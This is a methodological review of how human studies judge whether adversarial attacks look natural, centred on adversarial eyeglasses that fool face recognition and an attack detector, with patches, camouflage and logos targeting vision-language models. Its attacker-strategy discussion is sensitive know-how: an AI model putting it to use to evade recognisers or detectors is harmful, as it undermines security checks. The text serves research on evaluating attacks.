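If a paper reported only how often people marked attack frames as real, the figure would be 40% for both groups. But the students can often tell attack frames from ordinary ones, and they accept so many attack frames partly because they tend to mark any frame as real. The online workers mark fewer than half of all frames as real and can hardly tell the two kinds apart. Only the workers' answers suggest that attack frames look like ordinary ones, and only when both are presented in the same way.

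This also happens with real data. For the legal evidence, d′ calculated from the overall rates is about 0.52 for receipts and 0.66 for damaged electronics. People accepted synthetic pictures of damage more often than synthetic receipts, yet they were slightly better at telling the pictures of damage from real ones.

A high detection rate can be just as misleading. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), human observers correctly identified 84.7% of the AI-generated portraits and 85.7% of the real photographs. The AI model Claude Opus 4.8 identified 96.2% of the generated portraits but only 31.8% of the real photographs, because it called most images AI-generated. The overall rates give a d′ of about 2.1 for the people and 1.3 for the model. Researchers who use AI models as observers to save money would need to check for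 bias in either direction, since other models in the same study were just as strongly biased towards answering "real".

Bias can also vary from item to item. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), people who had picked a picture as their favourite called it human-made 87% of the time when a person had made it and 68% of the time when an AI had. For other people judging the same pictures, the rates were 65% and 46%. Both rates were about 22 points higher for favourites, so people who liked a picture were much more likely to call it human-made but only slightly better at telling whether it was. Attractive attack frames might get a high marked-real rate for the same reason, so the ordinary frames should be about as attractive.

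Researchers need to calculate people's bias from how they label the images, because asking them about it does not work well. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), 89% of one group said they were more inclined to call an image AI-generated when they could not decide. Yet the group recognised only about 40% of the AI-generated images and took the rest for real.

Perfect scores and "not sure" answers both complicate calculating d′ for each participant. If someone marks all 15 real frames as real, R is 1 and Z(1) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, which here gives 15.5 / 16, or about 0.97. That study also let participants answer "not sure" and excluded those answers from d′. Excluding them can change the reported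 rates. If 40 of 100 answers are "real", 40 are "generated" and 20 are "not sure", the marked-real rate is 40% with the unsure answers and 50% without them.

Percent-correct scores from different test formats are not comparable. An unbiased person with a d′ of 1 is right about 69% of the time when judging items one at a time, half of them real, and about 76% of the time when choosing between two.

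### What participants are told and shown

Sharif and colleagues told participants that they were developing an algorithm for designing eyeglass patterns. This cover story kept participants from thinking about face recognition or deception, so they judged the glasses as products. But they also learned from it that an algorithm had made some of the patterns, which few people would consider when looking at a stranger's glasses. A story about airport security would give participants concerns closer to a guard's but make them more suspicious than most guards are. Researchers need a noticing task to learn whether people become suspicious without a prompt.

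A flat picture of the frames is easy to standardise, and any difference in the answers must come from the pattern, but the picture leaves out the wearer, the lighting and the setting. Showing the object in use brings these back but makes the result depend on the chosen view. Li and colleagues found that one attack on cars looked more natural than another overall, but less natural at some angles and distances. They recommend testing attacks under several conditions, since researchers who use only one may happen to choose one where their attack looks unusually natural. Testing at several image resolutions is worthwhile for the same reason.

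Viewing times vary greatly between studies. Li and colleagues showed each car for 2.5 seconds. The eyeglass study took three minutes on average for 30 pairs, or at most about six seconds a pair. *HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019), a standard test for generated images, adapts the viewing time to each person. The time starts at half a second, gets shorter while the person keeps answering correctly and longer after mistakes, and settles near the shortest time the person needs. A cheaper version has no time limit.

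Giving observers unlimited time makes the test stricter. If they cannot tell the frames apart even then, they are unlikely to do so at a glance. But if they succeed after a minute of zooming in, we learn little about whether a guard could do so in three seconds. Kamali and colleagues randomly varied the viewing time from one second to no limit, so they did not have to pick one.

People's standards also shift during a test. In the same experiment, participants called 63% of images fake at the start, but this bias shrank after a few images. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) notes that several other studies found the opposite bias, towards accepting material as authentic, so researchers cannot assume the bias runs in one direction and correct for it. Practice items help participants settle, and a random order keeps the early answers from all falling on the same frames.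 Telling participants whether each answer was right can teach them what to look for. *Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios* (2020) describes a study that tested the effect of feedback by randomly giving it to some of its 496 participants but not to others.

The proportion of fake items matters most. Half of the frames in the eyeglass study were attacks, while almost none would be at a real passport gate. Zhou and colleagues also used half real and half generated images, and told people so, because online workers might otherwise learn the ratio from each other and start with different expectations. But someone who knows that half the items are fake may keep looking for flaws until she has rejected about half.

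The quality of the fakes also affects how people judge the real items. When Zhou and colleagues tested the weakest of four GANs, people judged 1.7% of its faces and 94.1% of the real faces to be real. With the best GAN, they judged 62.2% of the generated faces and 60.7% of the real ones to be real, even though the real faces came from the same collection both times. Researchers therefore cannot take the marked-real rate for ordinary frames from another study. They also should not freely mix attacks in one session, since a few garish frames could make mediocre ones look genuine.

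Researchers can check for such effects by varying the mix that observers expect. *Represented but misread* (2026) did this with language models that judged whether an AI or a person had written a text. Some prompts stated that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. The stated share should change a judge's bias but not its sensitivity (d′). The same check would work with people. If d′ changed substantially with the stated share, researchers would have reason to distrust it as a measure of how different the frames look.

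### The observers

Online workers are cheap and easy to recruit in large numbers, but some rush. Zhou and colleagues paid people a bonus for each correct answer and admitted only those who had correctly judged at least 65% of both real and generated images in a qualifying test. This makes the test harder for an attacker because it excludes people who are careless or easily fooled, but the results apply to fairly skilled observers rather than the public. Li and colleagues recruited 126 people on a university campus. Their average age was 22, and they may disagree with older people about what looks normal on a car or a face.

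Recruiting trained staff to test an attack on a guarded gate does not guarantee skilled observers. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) tested 32 US government analysts. Before training, the analysts were right about 72% of the time, while members of the public had scored about 75% on the larger collection that supplied the images. A 30-minute lesson on the typical flaws of generated images raised the analysts' accuracy by nine percentage points and their d′ by 0.36, with no significant change in bias.

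The lesson's success suggests that d′ may rise over time even if it starts at zero. Zhao and colleagues found that a simple statistical model could separate GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy, using features that people made little use of, such as punctuation and typing errors. If adversarial frames share a similar clue, guards could learn to spot it after the first few cases. Researchers who recruit both experts and laypeople should report each group's results separately. *MIRROR* (2026), for example, had 50 participants who ranged from lay users to specialists in detecting generated images, and an average for all 50 would depend on how many of each took part.

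The number of judgements for each item limits what researchers can conclude about it. If ten people judge a pair of glasses and half call them real, the margin of error is about 31 percentage points either way. The margin drops to about 20 points with 23 people and 10 points with 100. Li and colleagues collected at least ten ratings for each image. That is a small number for judging a single picture, but they had 384 pictures of each type of car, so their averages for whole attacks are much more reliable.

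Adding observers does not make up for testing too few items. Lapid and colleagues' 40 participants rated only three patches per attack, and the three from Hu and colleagues' attack scored 25, 54 and 100. Choosing a different three could have changed the ranking, even with thousands of participants. Zhou and colleagues found that about 30 people were enough for a stable score when each judged 100 images drawn from a pool of 10,000.

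The study of analysts shows how to learn more from a small group. Most of its real and generated images came in pairs with similar content, so differences in subject matter could not easily explain the answers. Half of the analysts saw one set of images before the lesson and the other set after it, while the rest saw the sets in the opposite order. Kamali and colleagues also preregistered their main analysis, reported where they departed from the plan, and checked the results image by image to see whether a few unusual pictures had produced the effect.

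### A checklist for published studies

Anyone who reads that people found an attack inconspicuous, natural or realistic can check the following:

1. What exactly did participants have to decide? If they labelled frames as "real" or "generated", the study measured realism, whatever the paper's title says.
2. Did they also judge ordinary items? Without these, the study can only rank attacks against each other.
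3. Did the ordinary items have the same shape, resolution and processing as the attacks, and were they of a similar style?
4. Does the paper give the marked-real rates for both kinds of item, so that a reader can calculate d′?
5. How did the researchers choose the attack items, how many did they reject, and did they remove any after seeing the answers?
6. What did participants know about the purpose of the study and the share of fakes, and did they receive practice or feedback?
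7. Did they see a flat pattern or the object in use, at what size and for how long?
8. Do the participants resemble the people whom the attacker would have to get past?
9. How many different items represent each attack, and how many people judged each one?
10. Did the researchers fix their analysis in advance, and do the results hold for most items or only for a few?

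## Analysing the answers: the eyeglass study

Sharif and colleagues ran their user study twice. In both rounds, participants marked AGN eyeglasses as real less often than ordinary pairs, but more often than eyeglasses from the 2016 attack. How much this shows about inconspicuousness depends on the size of the differences, the statistics behind them, and which eyeglasses the researchers chose to emphasise.

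### Two rounds of answers

For the first version of the paper, from December 2017, Sharif and colleagues recruited 353 people in the United States through Prolific, a crowdsourcing service. Each person judged ten ordinary and ten attack pairs of eyeglasses in random order, which produced 7,060 judgements. For the published version of 2019, they recruited 301 people, who each judged 15 pairs of each kind, producing 9,030 judgements. The 301 participants were between 18 and 73 years old, with a median age of 29, and received $1.50 each.

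Both rounds showed participants flat patterns in a single frame shape and used the cover story about designing eyeglasses. In the table below, "digital" frames were made to be added to a photograph by computer. "Physical" frames were made to be printed and worn in front of a camera, but participants saw these as flat patterns too. A dash means the paper's results table doesn't give that figure.

| Eyeglasses | Marked real, first version | Marked real, published version |
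|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 61% |
| AGN, all | 47% | 47% |
| AGN, digital | 51% | 49% |
| AGN, physical | 43% | 45% |
| AGN, digital, also fooling an attack detector | 42% | 43% |
| AGN, digital dodging, one wearer | 56% | 52% |
| AGN, dodging, many wearers | 40% | 38% |
| 2016 attack, all | 41% | – |
| 2016 attack, digital | – | 31% |
| 2016 attack, physical | – | 34% |
| 2016 attack with capped colour changes, digital | – | 30% |

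Participants rejected 39% of the ordinary eyeglasses in the published study, so an attack has to match an acceptance rate of 61%. That target is uncertain, however, because Sharif and colleagues remark that participants accepted fewer ordinary pairs when the attack pairs were inconspicuous. Zhou and colleagues found a similar effect with faces.

The paper does not specify whether each participant saw one kind of attack or a mixture. If some people saw only AGN frames, they may have marked fewer than 61% of the ordinary pairs as real, while people who saw only frames from the 2016 attack may have marked more. The fair comparison for AGN frames would then be the share of ordinary pairs that the same people marked as real, which the paper does not report. The 14-point gap between 61% and 47% could therefore be somewhat too large.

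### The size of the gap

Sharif and colleagues express the differences as *odds ratios*. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For ordinary eyeglasses, the odds of a "real" answer are 0.61 / 0.39 = 1.564. For AGN eyeglasses, they are 0.47 / 0.53 = 0.887. The odds ratio is 1.564 / 0.887, or about 1.76.

The published odds ratio is 1.71. Rounding explains the difference, since rates of 60.6% and 47.4% would give that ratio and appear in the table as 61% and 47%.

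The caption of the published table wrongly describes odds ratios as ratios of probabilities. It states that an odds ratio of 1.71 means eyeglasses in the first group are 1.71 times "as likely to be selected as real" as those in the second. Participants marked 61% of the first group, the ordinary pairs, as real and 47% of the second, so the ratio of the rates is 0.61 / 0.47 = 1.30. A ratio of 1.71 would require a rate of about 80% for the ordinary pairs. The first version's caption correctly referred to the odds.

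The error makes the AGN frames look worse than they were compared with ordinary glasses, and it also exaggerates their advantage over the 2016 attack. For digital frames, the published odds ratio between AGN and the 2016 attack is 2.19, while the ratio of the rates, 49% to 31%, is about 1.58.

Z(0.61) is 0.28 and Z(0.47) is −0.08, so participants' sensitivity, d′, was about 0.35, which is small. A person who judged 15 ordinary and 15 AGN pairs at these rates would accept about nine of the ordinary pairs and seven of the AGN pairs. She would judge 61% of the ordinary pairs and 53% of the AGN pairs correctly, for a *balanced accuracy* (the average of the two) of 57%. That is about 17 correct answers out of 30, compared with an average of 15 from guessing.

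These figures come from pooled answers, so individual participants may have done much better or worse. Suppose half of them guessed, marking 50% of each kind as real, while the other half marked 72% of the ordinary pairs and 44% of the AGN pairs. The pooled rates would still be 61% and 47%, but the second half would have a d′ of about 0.73. An attacker should worry more about observant people like these than about the average participant, since a single guard who notices the eyeglasses can stop her.

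Pooling the answers also hides the fact that some people call frames real more readily than others. If one person marks 84% of ordinary frames and 50% of attack frames as real, and another marks 50% and 16%, each has a d′ of about 1. Their pooled rates are 67% and 33%, which give a d′ of 0.88. The average participant's d′ in the eyeglass study may therefore have been slightly higher than the pooled value of 0.35.

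### The chi-square test

Even if people cannot tell the two kinds of eyeglasses apart, the two rates will probably differ somewhat by chance. Sharif and colleagues checked for this with the *chi-square test of independence*, which compares the observed counts with the counts expected if the kind of eyeglasses had no effect on the answer.

The published table gives rates without counts, so this example assumes 1,000 judgements of each kind. The expected counts are in brackets:

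| | Marked real | Marked generated |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 610 (540) | 390 (460) |
| AGN | 470 (540) | 530 (460) |

Participants gave 1,080 "real" answers out of 2,000, or 54%. If the kind made no difference, each row should contain about 540 of them. The test statistic adds up the squared differences between observed (O) and expected (E) counts, each divided by the expected count:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

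Every cell differs from its expected count by 70, so the sum is 4,900/540 + 4,900/460 + 4,900/540 + 4,900/460, or about 39.5. For a table with two rows and two columns, chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a value at least as large as the one observed. For 39.5 it is far below 0.01, and the published p-value for this comparison is also below 0.01.

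The statistic depends on the number of judgements as well as the rates. With 100 judgements of each kind and the same rates, it drops to 3.95, just above the usual threshold. With 50 of each, it is 1.97, and the difference is no longer significant.

### Correcting for several comparisons

The published table lists seven comparisons. If none of the differences were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. Sharif and colleagues guarded against such false positives with the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For seven tests, each p-value would have to be below 0.05 / 7, or about 0.007. Multiplying every p-value by seven and keeping the threshold at 0.05 has the same effect.

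Sharif and colleagues do not say which of these they did, and the choice affects whether one result is significant. The p-value for the comparison between digital AGN frames with and without a detector to fool is 0.02, which misses the threshold of 0.007 if it is uncorrected. They describe the difference as a finding and mark only one comparison in the table as not significant, so the p-values probably include the correction already.

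### Thirty answers from one person

The chi-square test assumes that the judgements are independent. *Decisions of Greek Courts Securing the Right of Parent–Child Communication*, an unrelated study that also uses it, lists the test's usual assumptions, including that each subject contributes to only one cell of the table. In the eyeglass study, each participant gave 30 answers and could contribute to all four cells.

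Answers from one person tend to resemble each other. Someone who thinks no optician would sell bright frames will reject nearly every bright pair, and 15 such answers provide less information than one answer each from 15 people. A common approximation estimates the equivalent number of independent judgements by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person. With 15 answers per person and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 2.4, so the 4,515 judgements of ordinary eyeglasses in the published study would provide about as much information as 1,880 independent ones.

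A participant's general tendency to answer "real" distorts a comparison less when the same people judged both groups of eyeglasses. Every participant saw both ordinary and attack frames, so the tendency raises both rates and largely cancels out. A test that ignores it may even be too cautious for this comparison. If different people judged the two groups, as may be the case for AGN frames and those from the 2016 attack, the tendency doesn't cancel out, and differences between the people could look like differences between the eyeglasses.

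The same problem arises with the designs. If 40 people reject the same unusually ugly pair, we learn little about AGNs beyond that pair. The paper does not state how many different designs each group contained.

A *mixed-effects logistic regression* can deal with both problems. It estimates the effect of the kind of eyeglasses while allowing participants to differ in how often they answer "real" and designs to differ in how often they receive that answer. Sharif and colleagues used this type of model elsewhere in the paper to analyse how head angle and lighting affected the attack, but they used the chi-square test for the user study.

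The gap between ordinary and AGN frames is still probably real, since it was 13 points in the first round and 14 in the second, even though the number of items per person changed in between. The evidence for smaller differences, such as 49% against 43% for the detector, depends more on the independence assumption.

### The researchers' own criterion

Under Sharif and colleagues' standard, the rate at which participants marked attack glasses as real must not differ significantly from the rate for ordinary glasses. The AGN set as a whole fails because its rate was 47%, significantly lower than the 61% for ordinary glasses.

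The introduction to the first version nevertheless claimed that AGNs can create eyeglasses that "appear as inconspicuous to a human as normal eyeglasses". This can be true of some pairs, but not of the set as a whole. The published version places more emphasis on the improvement over earlier attacks, and calls the lower realism "expected" because the attack glasses must meet additional objectives.

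Neither version reports a test of the smaller AGN groups against ordinary glasses. Digital dodging for one wearer, the easiest attack, came closest, at 56% against 60% in the first round and 52% against 61% in the second. The four-point gap might well have met the researchers' criterion, but the nine-point gap would probably have failed it if participants judged at least 200 such pairs.

The criterion is also too lenient, because a difference can fail to be significant simply because the study is small. A researcher could therefore get a favourable result by recruiting fewer people. With 50 independent judgements of each kind, the gap between 61% and 47% would have a p-value of about 0.16, and the AGN frames would have counted as inconspicuous.

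The Bonferroni correction adds to this problem. By requiring stronger evidence of a difference, it guards against false claims that two groups differ but makes it easier to claim that they don't. For example, Sharif and colleagues report no significant difference between digital and physical AGN frames, which had rates of 49% and 45%, with a p-value of 0.26. If that value includes a correction for seven tests, the uncorrected one was about 0.04. The first round had found a gap in the same direction, 51% against 43%, with a p-value of 0.05. Given both results, physical frames probably look slightly less real than digital ones.

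To show that two kinds of eyeglasses look equally real, researchers need an *equivalence test*. They first decide how large a difference they are willing to ignore, for example five percentage points, and then check whether the plausible range for the true difference lies entirely within that limit. Fazlija and colleagues follow the same idea when they set a limit of 0.2 rating points on the difference between altered and real images. Small studies are less likely to pass such a test, because few judgements leave a wide range. For two rates near 50%, reducing the 95% margin of error on the difference to five points takes about 770 independent judgements of each kind of eyeglasses.

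The right limit depends on the attacker's situation. Five points might be negligible for someone who passes one guard once, but too much for someone who must pass the same checkpoint every day.

### The improvement over the 2016 attack

The published study gives good support to the weaker claim that AGN frames look more real than frames from the older attack. Participants marked 49% of digital AGN frames as real, compared with 31% for the 2016 attack and 30% for the version that capped the colour changes. For physical frames, the rates were 45% for AGN and 34% for the 2016 attack. All three differences had p-values below 0.01. The d′ for telling digital frames from ordinary glasses was about 0.30 for AGN and 0.78 for the 2016 attack, so the older frames were much easier to recognise as fake.

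The digital comparison is not quite fair to the older method, however, because its digital runs left out the penalties for total variation and non-printability. If participants saw frames from those runs, the low rate of 31% reflects an attack that was not designed to look ordinary, apart from staying within the outline of the frames. The physical comparison is the better test of learning from examples against hand-written rules, because frames for printing needed those penalties. The newer method's advantage is 11 points in the physical comparison and 18 in the digital one.

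The advantage was smaller in the first round. Participants marked 47% of AGN frames as real, compared with 41% of frames from the 2016 attack, an odds ratio of 1.33. The AGN rate was the same in both rounds, but the rate for the older attack was much lower in the second. The change in the digital baseline may explain part of this drop, but even the older attack's physical frames, at 34%, were well below 41%. The choice of examples from the older attack may also have differed. The improvement is therefore best quoted as a range of six to 18 points, depending on the round and the type of frames.

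The loose cap on colour changes hardly affected how real the frames looked; the figures were 30% with the cap and 31% without it.

### What extra demands cost

Each additional requirement on the attack made the eyeglasses look less real. One requirement was to fool both the face recogniser and an attack detector, a second neural network that examined the recogniser's internal signals for signs of an attack. In the first version of the paper, the detector made no errors on its initial test, but an AGN trained to fool both networks still succeeded in every dodging attempt and in at least 90% of impersonations. Adding this requirement lowered the rate at which participants marked the eyeglasses as real from 49% to 43% in the published study and from 51% to 42% in the first version.

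In his 2019 presentation, Bauer calls this a "minor impact to conspicuousness". Six points is about half the gap between ordinary and AGN frames, so "moderate" might be a better word. The drop might also have been larger if the comparison had been limited to VGG. The first version describes a detector only for the VGG recognisers, while the frames made without a detector were for both VGG and OpenFace. Frames for VGG tended to look more real, at least among the physical ones, where the first-round figures were 49% for VGG and 37% for OpenFace.

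OpenFace is a much smaller network than VGG, with 3.74 million parameters in its original form against about 268.5 million, yet fooling it required odder-looking frames. Sharif and colleagues suggest that a design like OpenFace may be a more promising basis for a robust system. The user study also gives a reason to consider the appearance of attacks, as well as their success rates, when comparing defences. A defence that never stops an attack may still force the attacker to wear frames that a guard would notice.

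Requiring frames to work for many wearers reduced their apparent realism the most. Participants marked 52% of the digital dodging frames for a single wearer as real, but only 38% of those meant for many people. In the first round, the rates were 56% and 40%. To confuse the recogniser about many faces, a pattern must override a wider range of features than one that exploits only what distinguishes a single face, so the generator probably has fewer ordinary-looking options.

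Grouping similar faces may have made these shared frames less conspicuous than before, but their 38% is only four points above the result for the physical frames from the 2016 attack. An attacker who wants to distribute a few designs to a large group loses most of the AGN's improvement in realism.

These comparisons suggest that fooling the recogniser causes at least part of the gap between AGN and ordinary glasses. They don't show how much, because the study did not include frames from the pretrained generator, before the attack changed it. If participants had marked 55% of those frames as real, six of the 14 points would come from the generator's imperfect imitation of eyeglasses and eight from the attack, so a better generator would help. If they had marked 61% as real, the attack would account for the whole gap, and a better generator might do little to reduce it.

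### The best 26%

Sharif and colleagues consider a different result the best indicator of inconspicuousness in practice. They sorted each group of eyeglasses by how often participants marked them as real. On average, participants marked the best 26% of digital AGN frames as real as often as the best 50% of ordinary frames, which was more than 60% of the time. The best 14% of physical AGN frames reached that level. The figures in the first version were 30% for digital frames and 10% for physical ones.

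Half of the ordinary pairs reached a rate of 60%, so this was roughly the rate of a typical ordinary pair. If AGN frames looked just like ordinary ones, half of them would reach it too. Only 26% of the digital frames and 14% of the physical ones did, and the rest looked less real than a typical ordinary pair.

Two sets can also pass the same threshold and still differ on average. If the best ordinary pairs had rates between 60% and 95% and the best AGN pairs had rates between 60% and 70%, both sets would pass, but the ordinary pairs could look more real on average. The paper states that the averages were equal but doesn't give them.

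A more serious problem is that the study used the same ratings to choose the best frames and to describe them. Some pairs get a high rating because they look real, and others because the people who judged them were generous. Choosing the highest-rated pairs favours both kinds. If new people judged the chosen pairs, the ratings would probably fall.

The size of this effect depends on the number of judgements per pair. Suppose that every AGN pair had exactly the same true marked-real rate, 47%, so that no pair was any better than the others. Chance alone would still lift some of them to 60% or more:

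| Judgements per pair | Pairs that reach 60% by chance |
|---|---|
| 10 | 31% |
| 20 | 17% |
| 50 | 4.5% |

The paper does not say how many judgements each pair received, so readers cannot tell how much of the published 26% is due to chance. With ten judgements per pair, chance could produce a figure above 26% even if all the frames looked equally unconvincing, whereas with 50, most of the 26% would have to be genuinely better than average. Some AGN frames surely do look better than others, given how much the rates varied with the type of attack, but 26% is probably too high.

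The same effect raises the ordinary frames' average rating, since the researchers selected their best half in the same way, but it raises it less. Lucky ratings matter more when choosing the top quarter of a group than when choosing the top half. If all the pairs within each group were equally good and each had 20 judgements, selection would add roughly 14 points to the average rating of the best 26% of AGN frames and about nine points to the average for the best half of ordinary frames. The comparison is therefore biased in favour of the attack.

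The researchers could have avoided this by using half of the participants' answers to pick the best frames, then reporting how often the other half marked those frames as real. This would not have required any more data.

In his presentation, Bauer reports the result for physical frames without the threshold. He says that the most realistic 10% of them "are more realistic than average real eyeglasses", and then treats the requirement that the beholder doesn't notice the attack as met. But those frames ranked in the top 10% partly because of lucky ratings, and the participants only labelled patterns.

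Sharif and colleagues still have a good reason to look at the best frames, since an attacker can discard the worst ones. The average rate of 47% would apply only to an attacker who picked frames at random.

She could even copy the study to get ratings for a large number of frames. Paying 301 people $1.50 each would cost about $450, plus the service's fees. The top-rated pair would probably look somewhat less real to the next person than its rating suggests, but it would still tend to look more real than an average AGN pair. If she relied on her own taste instead, the result would depend on how well her taste matched other people's, which the study did not measure.

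An attacker who picks the most realistic-looking frames also needs them to fool the recogniser. The published results don't show whether the frames that looked most real also fooled it most reliably. Realism and success conflict during the generator's training, and if they also conflict in its output, the best-looking physical frames may be among the weaker attacks. A study of this attacker would start with frames that had already fooled the recogniser in front of a camera. One group of people would choose the most ordinary-looking pair, and a second group would judge it alongside ordinary pairs chosen in the same way.

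## Comparing realism ratings across other attacks

Of the 20 papers in Li and colleagues' survey that called their attack natural, only five tested the claim on people, and those five often neglected the gap between attacks and unaltered images. Eleven of the 20 argued that their attack closely imitated a natural image, but Li and colleagues doubt that imitating just any natural image is enough. A lifelike picture of a bird, for example, may look odd on the side of a car.

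### Studies by the attacks' own designers

*Adversarial Camouflage* reports a study of AdvCam, the attack that copies the style of a chosen picture. The researchers attacked each of 150 photographs of objects such as backpacks and mailboxes with AdvCam, a round adversarial patch, and PGD. PGD is a standard attack that changes many pixels slightly, here by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. After discarding failed attacks, they had 122 AdvCam images, 101 with patches and 132 from PGD.

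On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing service, 130 people labeled images one at a time as "natural and realistic" or "not natural or realistic", making 1,953 choices in total. They called AdvCam's images natural 80.7% of the time, PGD's 77.3% and the patches 19.0%.

AdvCam clearly looked better than the patch, but its lead over PGD was only 3.4 points, and each rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points. If the choices were independent, the true difference could plausibly range from one point in PGD's favour to eight in AdvCam's. This supports the paper's claim that AdvCam is about as stealthy as PGD, but only for digital images. In a physical test with a street sign, PGD needed a limit of 128 steps instead of 16, and the researchers themselves judged the result much less stealthy than AdvCam's.

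The paper doesn't mention showing participants any unaltered photographs, so we don't know how many of those they would have called natural. The task was also fairly easy for AdvCam because each image took its style from another photograph of the same kind of object. For example, one backpack was given the texture of another. The study did not include the paper's most striking examples, such as the altered price tag.

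The nine patches in the rating study by Lapid and colleagues received these scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100:

| Attack | Scores of the three patches | Published average |
|---|---|---|
| Lapid and colleagues (generator search with queries) | 58, 74, 85 | 72.3 |
| Hu and colleagues (generator search with gradients) | 54, 100, 25 | 59.6 |
| Older attack that adjusts pixels directly | 30, 12, 0 | 14.6 |

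The last average should be about 14.0, but this barely matters. First place depends on one patch, since Hu and colleagues' attack would average 77 and rank first without its lowest-rated patch. Both generator-based attacks did clearly better than the older one, whose best patch scored only 30.

The rescaling also hides how natural the patches looked. Suppose the lowest average was 2 on the original seven-point scale and the highest was 5. A score of 72.3 would then correspond to about 4.2, close to the middle of the scale. If the averages ran from 1 to 7, the same score would correspond to about 5.3. A tenth patch rated more natural than the others would lower every existing nonzero score, even if the ratings of the original nine stayed the same.

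Irshad and colleagues included real signs in their study of AdvWT, their attack that simulates damage to traffic signs. The 32 participants were between 23 and 35 years old, and 17 had a background in computer vision. Each rated ten groups of images from 1 (highly unrealistic) to 5 (highly realistic), with no time limit. Each group contained a real sign, an AdvWT sign, a sign with a laser beam across it and a sign with an artificial shadow. The real signs averaged 4.17, AdvWT 3.66, the laser attack 2.17 and the shadow attack 1.66.

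The researchers compared all four kinds of sign using a *Friedman test*, which ranks them from 1 to 4 for each participant and checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. If all 32 participants had produced the same order, the test statistic would have been 32 × 3 = 96. It was 72.33 (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁵), so they largely agreed.

That tiny p-value doesn't show that people rated AdvWT and real signs differently. The test could give a similar result if people had rated those two alike but consistently put the laser and the shadow last. Irshad and colleagues describe the 0.51-point gap between AdvWT and real signs as a close match, but they report no separate test of it. Part of the gap may come from the damage itself. The paper describes the comparison items only as real traffic signs, so they may have been undamaged, and people may rate a rusty sign lower even when the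 rust is genuine.

### Diffusion-made attacks

Since diffusion models can create very lifelike pictures, Fazlija and colleagues expected diffusion-based attacks to look more realistic than attacks that recolour a photograph. They tested three of each, all published by other researchers. Of the 599 people they invited, 346 passed the checks for colour vision, comprehension and attention and completed the study. Each person rated 50 real photographs and 50 images from one attack, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real).

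| Attack | Method | Altered images | Real images | Gap | Attempts that fooled the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Diffusion | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 8% |
| ACA | Diffusion | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | 43% |
| SemAdv | Recolouring | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | 14% |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | 45% |
| cAdv | Recolouring | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | 31% |
| NCF | Recolouring | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | 92% |

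No attack met the researchers' limit of 0.2, and the smallest gap, for AdvPP, was more than five times that. Diffusion attacks generally did better than the others, but SemAdv, which only shifts an image's hue and saturation, did better than DiffAttack. Among the diffusion attacks, DiffAttack often produced unnaturally smooth textures or garbled text, AdvPP deformed backgrounds, and ACA drew a new picture in which the main object tended to look abstract.

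People rated the real photographs lower when the altered ones were more convincing, as they did with faces and eyeglasses. Those who judged AdvPP images gave real photographs an average rating of only 0.59 and took almost 24 minutes, while most groups took 18 or 19.

This was a demanding test. The classifier had been trained to resist small changes, so the attacks had to alter the images more. Participants had practised on pairs of real and modified images and knew what kinds of changes to expect. They also judged whether somebody had modified the picture, which is stricter than judging whether it looks natural, because a person can notice a colour filter on a holiday photograph without finding it suspicious.

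*NatADiff* (2025), which describes another diffusion-based attack, reports how often people recognised the intended content of its images. Its 22 participants looked at 60 generated images and reported seeing the correct class in 91% of cases, the class that the attack was aiming for in 7%, and neither in 2%. The images therefore mostly kept their intended content, but the 91% is not a realism score, since people can recognise a goldfish even when it is badly drawn.

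### Patches, faces and logos

A very low detection rate can also mislead. *IAP* (2025) presents a patch meant to be invisible and tests it on 28 people with a background in machine learning, most of whom already knew about adversarial examples. Each person saw 20 pairs of one clean and one attacked image, ten made with the new method and ten with an older one. They could answer that the left image was adversarial, the right one was, both were, or neither was. They picked out the new patch in 4.2% of cases and the older one in 94.5%.

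The 4.2% is so low because participants could answer "both clean" whenever they were unsure. If they had been forced to choose left or right, guessing would have been correct half the time. The low rate means that the patch rarely convinced them that something was wrong, which is good for the attacker. But some might have had a faint suspicion that a forced choice would have revealed. The obvious patches in the other ten pairs may also have led them to expect more visible changes.

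In *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026), participants instead scored the artefacts in face images from 1 to 5. They used the same room and monitor, saw each image for two seconds and then had ten seconds to score it. The 100 images included 25 originals and 25 from each of three attacks. The paper concludes that its own attack, which changes the illumination, was less noticeable than the other two. A low artefact score suggests that an image is technically clean, but its lighting may still look strange.

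For clothing, *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) recolours the inside of a familiar logo and keeps its outline. The attack targets vision-language models, which process images and text, and must work in ordinary and infrared images at once. People rated these logos as more natural than the patches from competing attacks in both kinds of image. The paper's text does not say how many people took part. The researchers pasted the logos into images digitally, so the ratings do not cover logos printed on fabric. People who know the brand might also notice the wrong colours.

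None of these studies is about an accessory worn on the face. Wei and colleagues' complaint about the lack of measurements still applies to makeup, masks and bandages, and the eyeglass study remains the most detailed evidence on how such an object looks to people.

### The same attacks from many viewpoints

Most of these studies showed each attack under a single set of conditions. Li and colleagues built the Physical Attack Naturalness (PAN) dataset, which shows how much the conditions matter. They used CARLA, a driving simulator, to place seven versions of a car in the same scenes. One was clean, one had a harmless painted pattern, and five had been altered with published attacks (CAMOU, MeshAdv, AdvCam, UPC and DAS).

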